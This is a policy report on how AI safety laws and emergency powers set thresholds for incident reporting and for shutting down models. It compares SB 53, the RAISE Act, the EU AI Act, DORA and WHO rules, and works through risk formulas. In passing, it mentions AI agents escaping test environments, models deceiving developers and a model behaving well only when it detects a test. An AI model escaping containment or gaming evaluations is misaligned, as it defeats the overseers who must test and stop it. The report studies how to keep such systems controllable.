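The likelihood threshold, "foreseeable and material", is much vaguer, with no number, time window or required method of estimation. Lawyers usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, which is a low bar for any danger that companies already describe in their own safety policies. Whether such a danger meets the threshold therefore depends mostly on how "material" is interpreted.

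A material risk could mean any risk that isn't trivial. A California court could instead borrow the test from American securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, the required probability would fall as the possible harm grew. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths comes to 0.05 expected deaths, and so does a 1-in-20-million chance of a million deaths. A company using the first reading might dismiss the million-death risk as trivial, but under the *Basic* test it would have to treat both risks as material or neither.

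The word "foreseeable" could also cause trouble in the definition of an incident. If a model caused a disaster in a way nobody could have foreseen, a company might argue that the harm did not come from a "catastrophic risk", since that term covers only foreseeable risks. The argument would probably fail, because SB 53 tells courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and a death caused by loss of control would have to be reported anyway. Still, the definition of an incident didn't need to mention foresight, because a court can count the deaths after a disaster without deciding whether anyone should have expected it.

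From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether companies can tell in advance if they will be covered. Those are good criteria for any trigger, but the yearly review doesn't cover the 50-person floor or the phrase "foreseeable and material". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a yearly report is too weak a way to keep a law up to date. The advocacy group wants agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards.

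### What a court made of "significant risk"

American judges have already ruled on how much proof a regulator needs before acting on an uncertain risk. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, and industry groups sued. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA had assumed that no level of exposure was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it considered feasible. It had little evidence of how many workers would fall ill at levels between 1 and 10 parts per million.

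The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Four of the nine justices reasoned that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant risk". The statute did not contain that phrase. The justices inferred the requirement from the statute's definition of safety standards as "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces.

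The justices gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance that someone would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. These probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and the justices left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them.

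OSHA later adopted the higher example, an illustration in the judgment, as a benchmark that is close to a threshold. It commonly treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of death over a 45-year working life as significant. In 1987, it again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

Like the American nuclear limit, OSHA's benchmark applies to each person separately. The justices had no reason to consider how the acceptable probability should change when a single event could kill everyone.

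The precedent also has limited authority here. It interprets a federal workplace law, and California's courts don't have to read "material" the same way. Its reasoning didn't have a majority either, because the fifth vote came from Justice Rehnquist, who thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the decision to the agency without guidance. The four dissenters objected that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty, since an agency might be unable to quantify a real danger.

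That objection is even stronger for AI catastrophes. OSHA could study workers who were already sick, but nobody can count past victims of an AI-assisted epidemic. A law that lets a regulator act only on a "significant risk" might force the regulator to defend an estimate on which experts differ by orders of magnitude. The legislature can reduce that problem by stating what evidence is enough, who has the burden of proof and how cautious the assumptions may be.

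### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, went further than California's law. It required safety protocols and also forbade companies to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation favoured this ban because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. The word "unreasonable" lets a court weigh the danger against the cost of preventing it, but like "material", it sets no numerical threshold.

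The first version also made the theft of model weights or a failure of safety controls reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act much closer to California's by adopting similar definitions and dropping the ban on release. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

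The EU's AI Act sets its reporting trigger at much smaller harms. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report "serious incidents", and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

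Once the relevant duties apply, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, must report incidents within fixed deadlines: 15 days in general, ten after a death, and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". This wording addresses uncertainty about what caused a past harm, which is easier to deal with than uncertainty about a future catastrophe.

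| Rule | Smallest harm covered | Words for likelihood | Words for causation | Time limit | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Materially contribute" | None for the harm | Assess and manage it under the company's own framework |
| SB 53, stolen weights or loss of control | One death or bodily injury | None | "Results in" or "causing" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Report to the state, or in imminent danger to an appropriate authority |
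| SB 53, deception by a model | None | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | None | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | One death or another serious harm | None | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | "Without undue delay" | Report the incident and possible corrective measures |

Read literally, the EU definition, like California's, does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice address this by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that reading compelling, because the reports are meant to help regulators identify risks that companies know more about than regulators do. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a company that didn't report a theft could argue that the Act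 requires actual harm, and it might win.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examine whether rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to. They take 27 features that existing rules in AI and in fields such as public health and finance use to judge incidents, and reduce them to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order and decides whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, issue an alert or discard it.

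The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the incident, and the second is whether the law excludes it, for example because it is military. The third calls for immediate escalation if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights have been stolen or its developer has lost control of it, even if no harm has followed. The fourth groups incidents with a common cause. The next criteria are the type and severity of the harm, whether it can spread across borders, whether damage in one country is permanent and affects other countries, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share.

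Gomez and colleagues then tested the framework on ten incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

In one discarded incident, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. It failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed whether the accused used AI, so the later criteria about weapons and near misses were not considered. Discarding it may have been correct, since one of the accused already knew some toxicology. But a rule that requires proof of causation before anything else will discard a real AI-assisted plot if investigators are slow to examine the suspects' computers.

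In another incident, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image was severe enough to meet the framework's limit, so Gomez and colleagues grouped them and escalated the pattern. They report that the incident did not reach the required severity in any one category of harm on their numerical scale. Psychological harm among chatbot users also fell short, and they escalated that too. Both escalations therefore depended on the assessors' judgement that the scale was missing something.

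The study traces missed incidents to four patterns in the design of existing rules:

| Pattern | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for harm although the danger is visible earlier | Stolen weights | A short list of events that always count |
| The rule judges each incident separately | Thousands of abusive images | Grouping by common cause |
| Companies can't test the legal condition in practice | "Serious harm to a person's health" | Several measurable limits |
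| The rule looks for events when the harm is continuous | Mental distress among about 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT | An alarm when the rate rises above an agreed baseline |

The first remedy comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Lawmakers must still decide which events to list. Gomez and colleagues would include events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely without action, and no one can see both the danger and its results. The second condition still requires lawmakers to estimate a probability, but only once, when they write the list.

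The last pattern matters least for rare catastrophes, because a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people every week isn't rare. But it shows why one rule can't handle both rare and continuous harms. If a continuous harm always meets the rule's condition, the trigger will fire constantly and people will learn to ignore it.

These results are limited evidence about the laws, because Gomez and colleagues ran the incidents through their own framework and based their findings about SB 53 and the AI Act on reading the texts. As far as the paper describes, the people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged them. Without an independent list of incidents that should have been escalated, nobody can calculate how many the framework missed or how many false alarms it raised. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every type of risk and that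 other assessors might have judged them differently.

### Is the study right about SB 53?

Gomez and colleagues are mostly right about when SB 53 treats stolen model weights as a critical safety incident, but some of their details are wrong. They write that a theft counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, citing section 1107 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added to protect whistleblowers. The duty to report uses a separate definition, in the Business and Professions Code, that counts only death or bodily injury. The gap they identify is therefore wider than they say, because a theft that led to $900 million of damage but no injuries would meet the whistleblower definition without having to be reported as a theft.

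The study is right that deception by a model is the only kind of incident that SB 53 makes reportable before anyone is harmed. It is less accurate when it treats 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as the general threshold for moderate incidents. That threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and a single injury is enough to make loss of control reportable. The study's example of a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes psychological harm would still not be reportable, because it would involve neither bodily injury nor, probably, $1 billion in damage.

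The phrase "a single incident" also comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, but the conclusion Gomez and colleagues draw from it is correct. SB 53 does not require a company to add together related incidents that are too small to count individually.

Similar gaps exist outside California. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer. Like the earlier study, it found no rules for grouping small incidents and no duty to report near misses. Only 22% of the provisions it examined were in binding law. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned how a system is used as what it can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. The survey covers many more laws than the earlier study, but the two share two contributors, so it doesn't independently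 confirm the earlier reading of SB 53.

### How European banks count incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already sets measurable thresholds for when financial firms must report major failures of their computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries and a cost above €100,000.

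An incident generally counts as major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of the limits, which makes the rule less dependent on any one measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five limits, and that among incidents affecting critical services, a serious one has a 60% chance of crossing each limit and a minor one has a 10% chance, all independently. The rule would then classify about 91% of the serious incidents and 8% of the minor ones as major, compared with 60% and 10% if it used only one of the limits.

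| Limits that an incident must cross | Serious incident is caught | Minor incident causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99% | 41% |
| Any two | 91% | 8% |
| All five | 8% | 0.001% |

The last row resembles the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which paid only if an outbreak met every condition. Requiring only two conditions keeps most of the protection against false alarms without missing nearly all the real events. The advantage is smaller if the limits are related. Longer outages usually cost more, for example, so crossing limits on both duration and cost is weaker evidence than crossing two unrelated limits.

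DORA also requires a firm to treat repeated failures as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. For example, three outages that each cost €40,000 and affected 40,000 different clients would individually fall below both limits, but their combined totals of €120,000 and 120,000 clients would exceed them.

Another part of the rule covers a case closer to the theft of AI model weights. If someone maliciously breaks into a system that supports critical services, and the intrusion may lead to a loss of data, the incident counts as major even if it meets fewer than two of the limits and no customer has lost money.

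Copying DORA's numbers into an AI law would make little sense. Banks have frequent outages, so regulators can see which limits separate serious ones from routine ones. They have no similar record of models escaping their developers' control. DORA's limits also mostly measure damage to a service, and a theft of model weights can leave the AI company's service undisturbed. An AI law could still use DORA's grouping rule, its test of meeting two out of several conditions, and its separate route for intrusions.

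### Emergency powers proposed in autumn 2026

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. After AI agents repeatedly escaped from test environments, several proposals in the autumn of 2026 would have let governments stop a model. None had become law by 23 November, according to the Bureau of AI blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports, citing Politico, that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's controls.

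Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess companies and their models. If an evaluator found an "imminent enumerated risk", the risk would have to be reported to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

The floor is almost the same as California's, but "imminent" is much harder to meet than "material". A rare catastrophe with a steady yearly risk is hardly ever imminent. For example, Parry and colleagues' median forecast of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 comes to about 1 in 17,000 a week. Even if a model raised that risk tenfold, it would be only about 1 in 1,700 a week.

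A trigger that requires "imminent" danger can also come too late for some threats. By the time an attack with a biological weapon is imminent, the attackers may no longer need the model's help. An attack by AI agents could be over before an evaluator's 72 hours run out or a court can hold a hearing. "Imminent" fits best when a danger builds up visibly over days or weeks.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports objections that the draft's limits are high and that it was written by a company it would regulate. In The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other leading AI companies had done, but weaker than a competing House bill.

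Anthropic replied that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", and would require companies to test their models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a spokesperson called these sensible policies that the company had been promoting since June. A high threshold for a shutdown is easier to defend if testing, publication and independent evaluation reveal dangers earlier.

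The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Democrats have resisted attempts to weaken the safeguards that California, Illinois and New York enacted. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position now depends on whether this draft is strong enough to replace the state laws.

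The requirement for a judge also has a more practical motive. In June, federal export restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. A judge could protect companies from a government that acts on weak evidence or for political reasons, but a dangerous model would keep running during the court case.

California's proposal puts the risk of delay on the company. In November, the state published a report of recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The state could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public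 Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS Act, Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent danger above the 50-person or $1 billion floor | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
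| FRONTIER Act, House bill | The model is dangerous | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act, House outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | The federal government |
| California's report | Grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, that the company can't or won't contain | The state, with any court challenge afterwards |

If the state is wrong, the company loses business during the court case. Under the AEGIS draft, if the department is right, the public is exposed to the danger until the judge rules. Which arrangement is better depends on how bad each mistake would be and how often the official in charge would be wrong, but nobody has evidence on how often that would happen.

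The report also recommends cutting the normal deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. A shorter deadline would not affect thefts of model weights that fall outside the definition, so the recommendation to expand incident reporting could matter more, depending on how legislators word it. They could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them from January to put the recommendations into law.

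The House FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer, may cover more precursors to harm. According to Bureau of AI, an updated version includes civil penalties for near misses and wider reporting of deception by models and incidents involving critical infrastructure. Reporting near misses would give regulators the evidence they lack, but penalising them could discourage companies from searching their logs. The bill would work better if it instead penalised companies for hiding near misses or failing to look for them.

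Bureau of AI criticizes the terms "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" because they require judgement rather than measurement, so officials would have to decide under pressure what they mean. It advises companies to base their internal triggers on observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment. The AEGIS draft is more exact about severity, but an evaluator would still have to decide what "imminent" means.

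Evaluators may also hesitate to make that judgment. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so they keep getting work. The AEGIS draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. California's report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself.

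Even a clear trigger is of little use if nobody can carry out the action it triggers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off a data centre's electricity as a last resort. Officials might not know where the AI system was running, and in two recent cases data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California's report partly addresses this by requiring companies to prepare shutdown procedures and have independent experts test them, but it notes that a model already running on someone else's servers would be hard to switch off.

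## How should a trigger be worded so that it works despite the uncertainty?

Words such as "material" and "imminent" leave an official or a court to decide how likely a harm must be before someone has to act. The required likelihood should depend on the action, because monitoring a model more closely is far less burdensome than taking it off the market.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the expected harm

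Suppose an action costs C, the harm would cost L, and the action would avert a share e of the harm. If the harm has probability p, acting saves p × e × L on average. That is more than the action costs when

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model for six months costs $2 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, and averts half the expected damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. The threshold is then a catastrophe probability of $2 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.4%.

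The same formula gives a different threshold for each action:

| Action | Cost | Share of harm averted | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the row above it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access and closer monitoring | $200 million | 20% | 0.1% | |
| Six-month suspension | $2 billion | 50% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Permanent withdrawal | $50 billion | 90% | 5.6% | 12% |

The last column matters when a regulator is choosing between several actions. Suspension costs $1.8 billion more than restricted access and averts another 30% of the harm, so it is the better choice only if the probability of the harm is above 0.6%.

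Cheap actions are justified on much weaker evidence than costly ones. A rule with several steps also limits the cost of a wrong estimate, because a false alarm at the first step wastes $200 million instead of $50 billion.

Reversible actions have lower thresholds too, because a regulator who turns out to be wrong can end them early. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one month of tests will clear the suspended model, which would reduce the cost of the suspension from $2 billion to about $330 million. The expected cost is then about $670 million, and the threshold falls from 0.4% to about 0.13%.

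The formula requires the mean of an uncertain estimate, and in the earlier lognormal example the mean was about 50 times the median. The formula also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A legislature might likewise want a lower threshold for harm to people who gain nothing from AI.

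### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula is least reliable for irreversible harm because it uses averages, which are a sensible guide when the savings in most years can pay for the losses in a few. Suppose a government accepts a risk of just under 0.4% every year because removing it would cost slightly more than the expected damage. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33%. A country might accept that if it could rebuild, but human extinction would leave no one to benefit from the savings.

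Assigning a larger loss, L, to extinction doesn't solve the problem. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and even the smallest probability of extinction justifies any action. But some of those actions might themselves carry a small risk of extinction, and the formula could no longer show which option was better.

The formula also compares acting now with never acting, but a regulator can often wait for better evidence. Waiting is reasonable only if it leaves time to act later. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. For an irreversible step like this, a law could set a fixed limit on the risk and forbid the step until the estimated risk is below it, regardless of what is lost by waiting. The limit can't be zero, because delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before a model helps find a treatment.

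### Requiring one signal or two

A costly action needs stronger evidence, so a rule can require more than one signal before triggering it. For example, two signals might each perform like the earlier trigger at three incidents a year, with an 8% chance of flagging a safe system and a 76% chance of catching a dangerous one.

If either signal is enough to trip the trigger, a dangerous system goes undetected only when both signals miss it. If the signals are independent, this happens 24% × 24%, or about 6%, of the time, so the rule catches 94% of dangerous systems. A safe system passes only when neither signal fires, which happens 92% × 92%, or about 85%, of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 15%. If the rule requires both signals, the false-alarm rate falls to 8% × 8%, or 0.6%, but the detection rate also falls, to 76% × 76%, or 58%.

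These figures change if the signals tend to fire together. The table assumes the same correlation among safe systems as among dangerous ones.

| Correlation between the signals | Either one is enough: false alarms, detection | Both are necessary: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 15%, 94% | 0.6%, 58% |
| 0.5 | 12%, 85% | 4.3%, 67% |
| 1 (they always fire together) | 8%, 76% | 8%, 76% |

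The more correlated two signals are, the less the second one adds. Suppose one system in 100 is dangerous. After one signal, the chance that a system is dangerous is about 9%. After two, it is about 48% if the signals are independent but only about 14% if their correlation is 0.5, so a regulator who wrongly assumed independence would be far too confident that the system was dangerous.

Signals of AI risk are likely to be related. An assessor estimating a model's risk will look at its capability tests, so a high estimate and a high test score are partly the same evidence. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could distort both. Incidents in ordinary use, or a report from someone outside the company, would usually add more evidence than another test built from similar tasks.

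### How officials applied a two-of-four rule

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, contain a combined condition that officials have used for years. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a health event that meets at least two of four criteria:

- The event has a serious effect on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk that it will spread internationally.
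- There is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade.

A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether officials in different countries agree on which events to report to WHO. In 2009, they sent ten invented events to 193 national offices, and 142 replied. For six events, between 76% and 91% of the offices agreed that they should notify WHO. For the other four, the more popular answer had only 54–60% support.

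Many disagreements came from the wording. For instance, officials disagreed on whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was "serious". Haustein and colleagues write that complete agreement would require numerical thresholds for seriousness. Officials disagreed even more about the risk of international spread, partly because the guidance didn't make clear whether a dangerous germ was enough or whether its spread had to be imminent.

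The rule was simple, but 64% of the offices broke it at least once, for example by finding that an event met two criteria and then deciding not to notify. These departures generally improved the results. A panel of seven experts thought four of the events did not require notification, and the typical office correctly decided not to notify two of them. If the offices had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly excluded only one, without notifying significantly more of the events that did require it.

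*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the rule's accuracy on 175 real events, such as new infections and new forms of drug resistance. One investigator applied the four criteria using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

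The rule had flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts picked out (96%), but also 80 of the other 129, a false-alarm rate of 62%. A two-of-four rule using independent signals as good as those in the earlier example would detect about the same share of events, with a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

The WHO criteria do worse partly because two of them are vague. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement in only 50% of cases on whether an event was serious and 58% on whether it was unusual, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. These results come from one investigator, and real officials would have dismissed some of the minor events without applying the test. Even so, the results suggest that a rule for AI should define "serious" and "unusual" more precisely before anyone adjusts the number of criteria.

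WHO can tolerate many false alarms because a notification only starts a conversation. The same rule would be a poor basis for closing a border or suspending an AI model.

In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations to add a stricter category, the "pandemic emergency". According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), an international emergency caused by a communicable disease qualifies only if it meets four further conditions. There must be wide geographical spread, overwhelmed health systems and substantial disruption to society or the economy, or a "high risk" of each, so these three conditions can be met before the harm occurs. The emergency must also require rapid, coordinated international action.

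Under this arrangement, a country must share information even when there is little evidence, but WHO needs much more evidence before it declares the most serious kind of emergency. An AI law could follow the same pattern, although it would need to define "high risk".

### Leaving enough time to act

A trigger can be accurate and still fire too late. Coastal planners face this problem because sea walls take years to build and nobody knows exactly how fast the sea will rise. Many use adaptive planning, in which they prepare several measures and use monitoring to decide when to switch from one to the next.

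*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* uses "signposts" for the developments that planners track, such as sea level, and "triggers" for the values at which they change the policy. Changing the policy too early wastes money, while changing it too late allows avoidable damage. Before adopting a plan, planners should therefore test whether they could change course in time.

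For a stretch of coast in New Zealand, Traverse Environmental (2022) distinguishes between an early signal, a decision point and the point where the existing measures start to fail. The planners set the decision point early enough to finish the next measure before the existing ones start to fail.

An AI regulator could calculate the decision point in the same way. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, that scores rise by 5 points a month, and that new safeguards take four months to prepare. Work on the safeguards has to start at a score of 60. If scores might rise by 8 points a month, it has to start at 48. The safety margin then depends on the pace of progress and the time that safeguards take, both of which companies can measure. The margin would still be too small if capability jumped suddenly.

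Monitoring also takes time to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose floods of a certain height happen once a decade on average, and a rising sea doubles the rate. Planners want an alarm with at most a 5% chance of firing if nothing has changed. With 100 years of records, they could set it to fire at 16 floods. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of at least 16 floods is 4.9% at the old rate and 84% at the doubled rate.

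A century is too long to wait, so planners should watch smaller floods that happen more often. If these floods normally come once a year, ten years of records are enough to detect a doubling in their rate with the same reliability. Precursors are useful for AI for the same reason. If the industry normally had one precursor a month, a regulator could detect a doubling this reliably in ten months, though several new models might appear in that time.

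Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, apply a similar approach to New Zealand. They count how often the sea reaches a given height within a set monitoring period and estimate how likely a warning is to come too early or too late. They expected early signals to appear in ten-year monitoring periods beginning in 2021. They conclude that planners can be confident of triggering action, such as relocating a community, before the limit is reached, but can't easily avoid acting too early.

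Stephens and colleagues suggest also watching social, economic, political and cultural signals, which for a coastal town could include insurers withdrawing cover.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) treats the monitoring system as something planners have to design along with the plan. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* offers four criteria for judging one in advance: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Training compute would score well on observability but badly on relevance. The number of people an AI system has helped to plan an attack would be highly relevant, but hardly anyone could observe it.

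### Who has to prove what?

A law also has to specify how sure the decision-maker must be (the standard of proof) and which side loses if the evidence falls short (the burden of proof). The "cannot rule out" rule puts that burden on the company.

A "more likely than not" standard makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed detection are about equally bad. When the risk is a catastrophe, a missed detection is usually worse, so the company should bear the burden of proof when the required action is minor. The regulator could bear it for a long suspension, because a mistake would do much more damage to the company and its users.

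*Brief communication* (2024) proposes that planners using sea-level projections act on a scientific claim only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. It argues that planners should not have relied on an influential study that projected a rapid rise from the retreat of Antarctic ice. Accepting a claim too early can lead to bad decisions and then a confusing reversal. This is good advice for moving a town, but it would be too slow for restricting access to an AI model, which a company can do in a day and undo if the claim proves wrong.

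### What if the evidence is missing?

If a rule requires no action until there is evidence, a company benefits from not looking for any. Gomez and colleagues add that AI developers are often the only ones who can see an early danger and have the least incentive to report it. A threshold also can't work if nobody holds the data it depends on.

The WHO rule has become somewhat stricter about missing evidence. Under an older flowchart in WHO's *Annex 2 Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, an event that met fewer than two criteria was "not notified at this stage", and officials would reassess it when they knew more. The regulations also said that a country with too little information to complete the test "may" keep WHO informed and consult it, but the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should".

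WHO doesn't have to wait for a country to report an event. It can consider reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI regulator similarly needs a way to consider reports from sources other than AI developers. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian influence campaign that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. Even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the whole pattern.

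A stronger default would treat a required test as failed until the company produces the result. This should apply only to tests on a published list, because otherwise a regulator could block any model by requiring an impossible test.

Having several assessors make their estimates separately before they compare answers reduces the problem of biased evidence. Suppose each assessor's typical error is a factor of ten and the errors are independent. Averaging three estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the typical error to a factor of about four. But if all three assessors rely on the same mistaken threat model, averaging won't correct it.

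### When should a measure end?

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months. WHO can extend them by up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after it declares the emergency. The emergency ends when the event no longer fits the definition. WHO can still issue recommendations afterwards to prevent a recurrence or detect one quickly.

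Automatic expiry forces officials to justify a measure again, which protects companies from a temporary suspension becoming permanent through neglect. But it can also lift restrictions on a dangerous model because an official missed a deadline. WHO's recommendations are not binding, so it matters less if they lapse. For AI, a burdensome suspension could expire automatically while lighter restrictions continue until someone shows they are unnecessary.

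The threshold for lifting a measure should be lower than the one for imposing it. If both were set at a 0.1% risk, an estimate that moved between 0.09% and 0.11% would switch the restrictions on and off without any real change in the risk. If the restrictions ended only when the estimate fell below 0.05%, they would stay in place through such small revisions.

### Trying a threshold on past cases

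Even a carefully reasoned threshold can produce unexpected results. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to detect when people trust it too much or too little. It scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and responds when the gap between the scores exceeds a limit. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks.

Ding and colleagues set limits of 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for legal work, to make the system most sensitive where they judged the stakes highest. When they applied these limits to the 144 recorded steps, they found that the trigger would have fired on 103, or 72%. A limit of about 0.15 would have made it fire on only half the steps.

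| Task | Limit | Share of steps that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69% |
| Finance | 0.07 | 82% |
| Legal | 0.06 | 64% |

The strictest limit triggered the fewest alarms because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. All 15 sessions also began with the alarm already on, because the gap between the system's starting score of 0.925, which came from a general knowledge test, and the users' average starting trust of 0.66 was too wide.

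The responses and logs had problems too. When users trusted the system too much, a standard warning on its own left their trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. The policy prescribed explanations for excessive trust, but additional explanations narrowed the gap on only one of four occasions, while corrections narrowed it on all six. One session's log showed a limit of zero throughout, and three others showed the limit for a different task.

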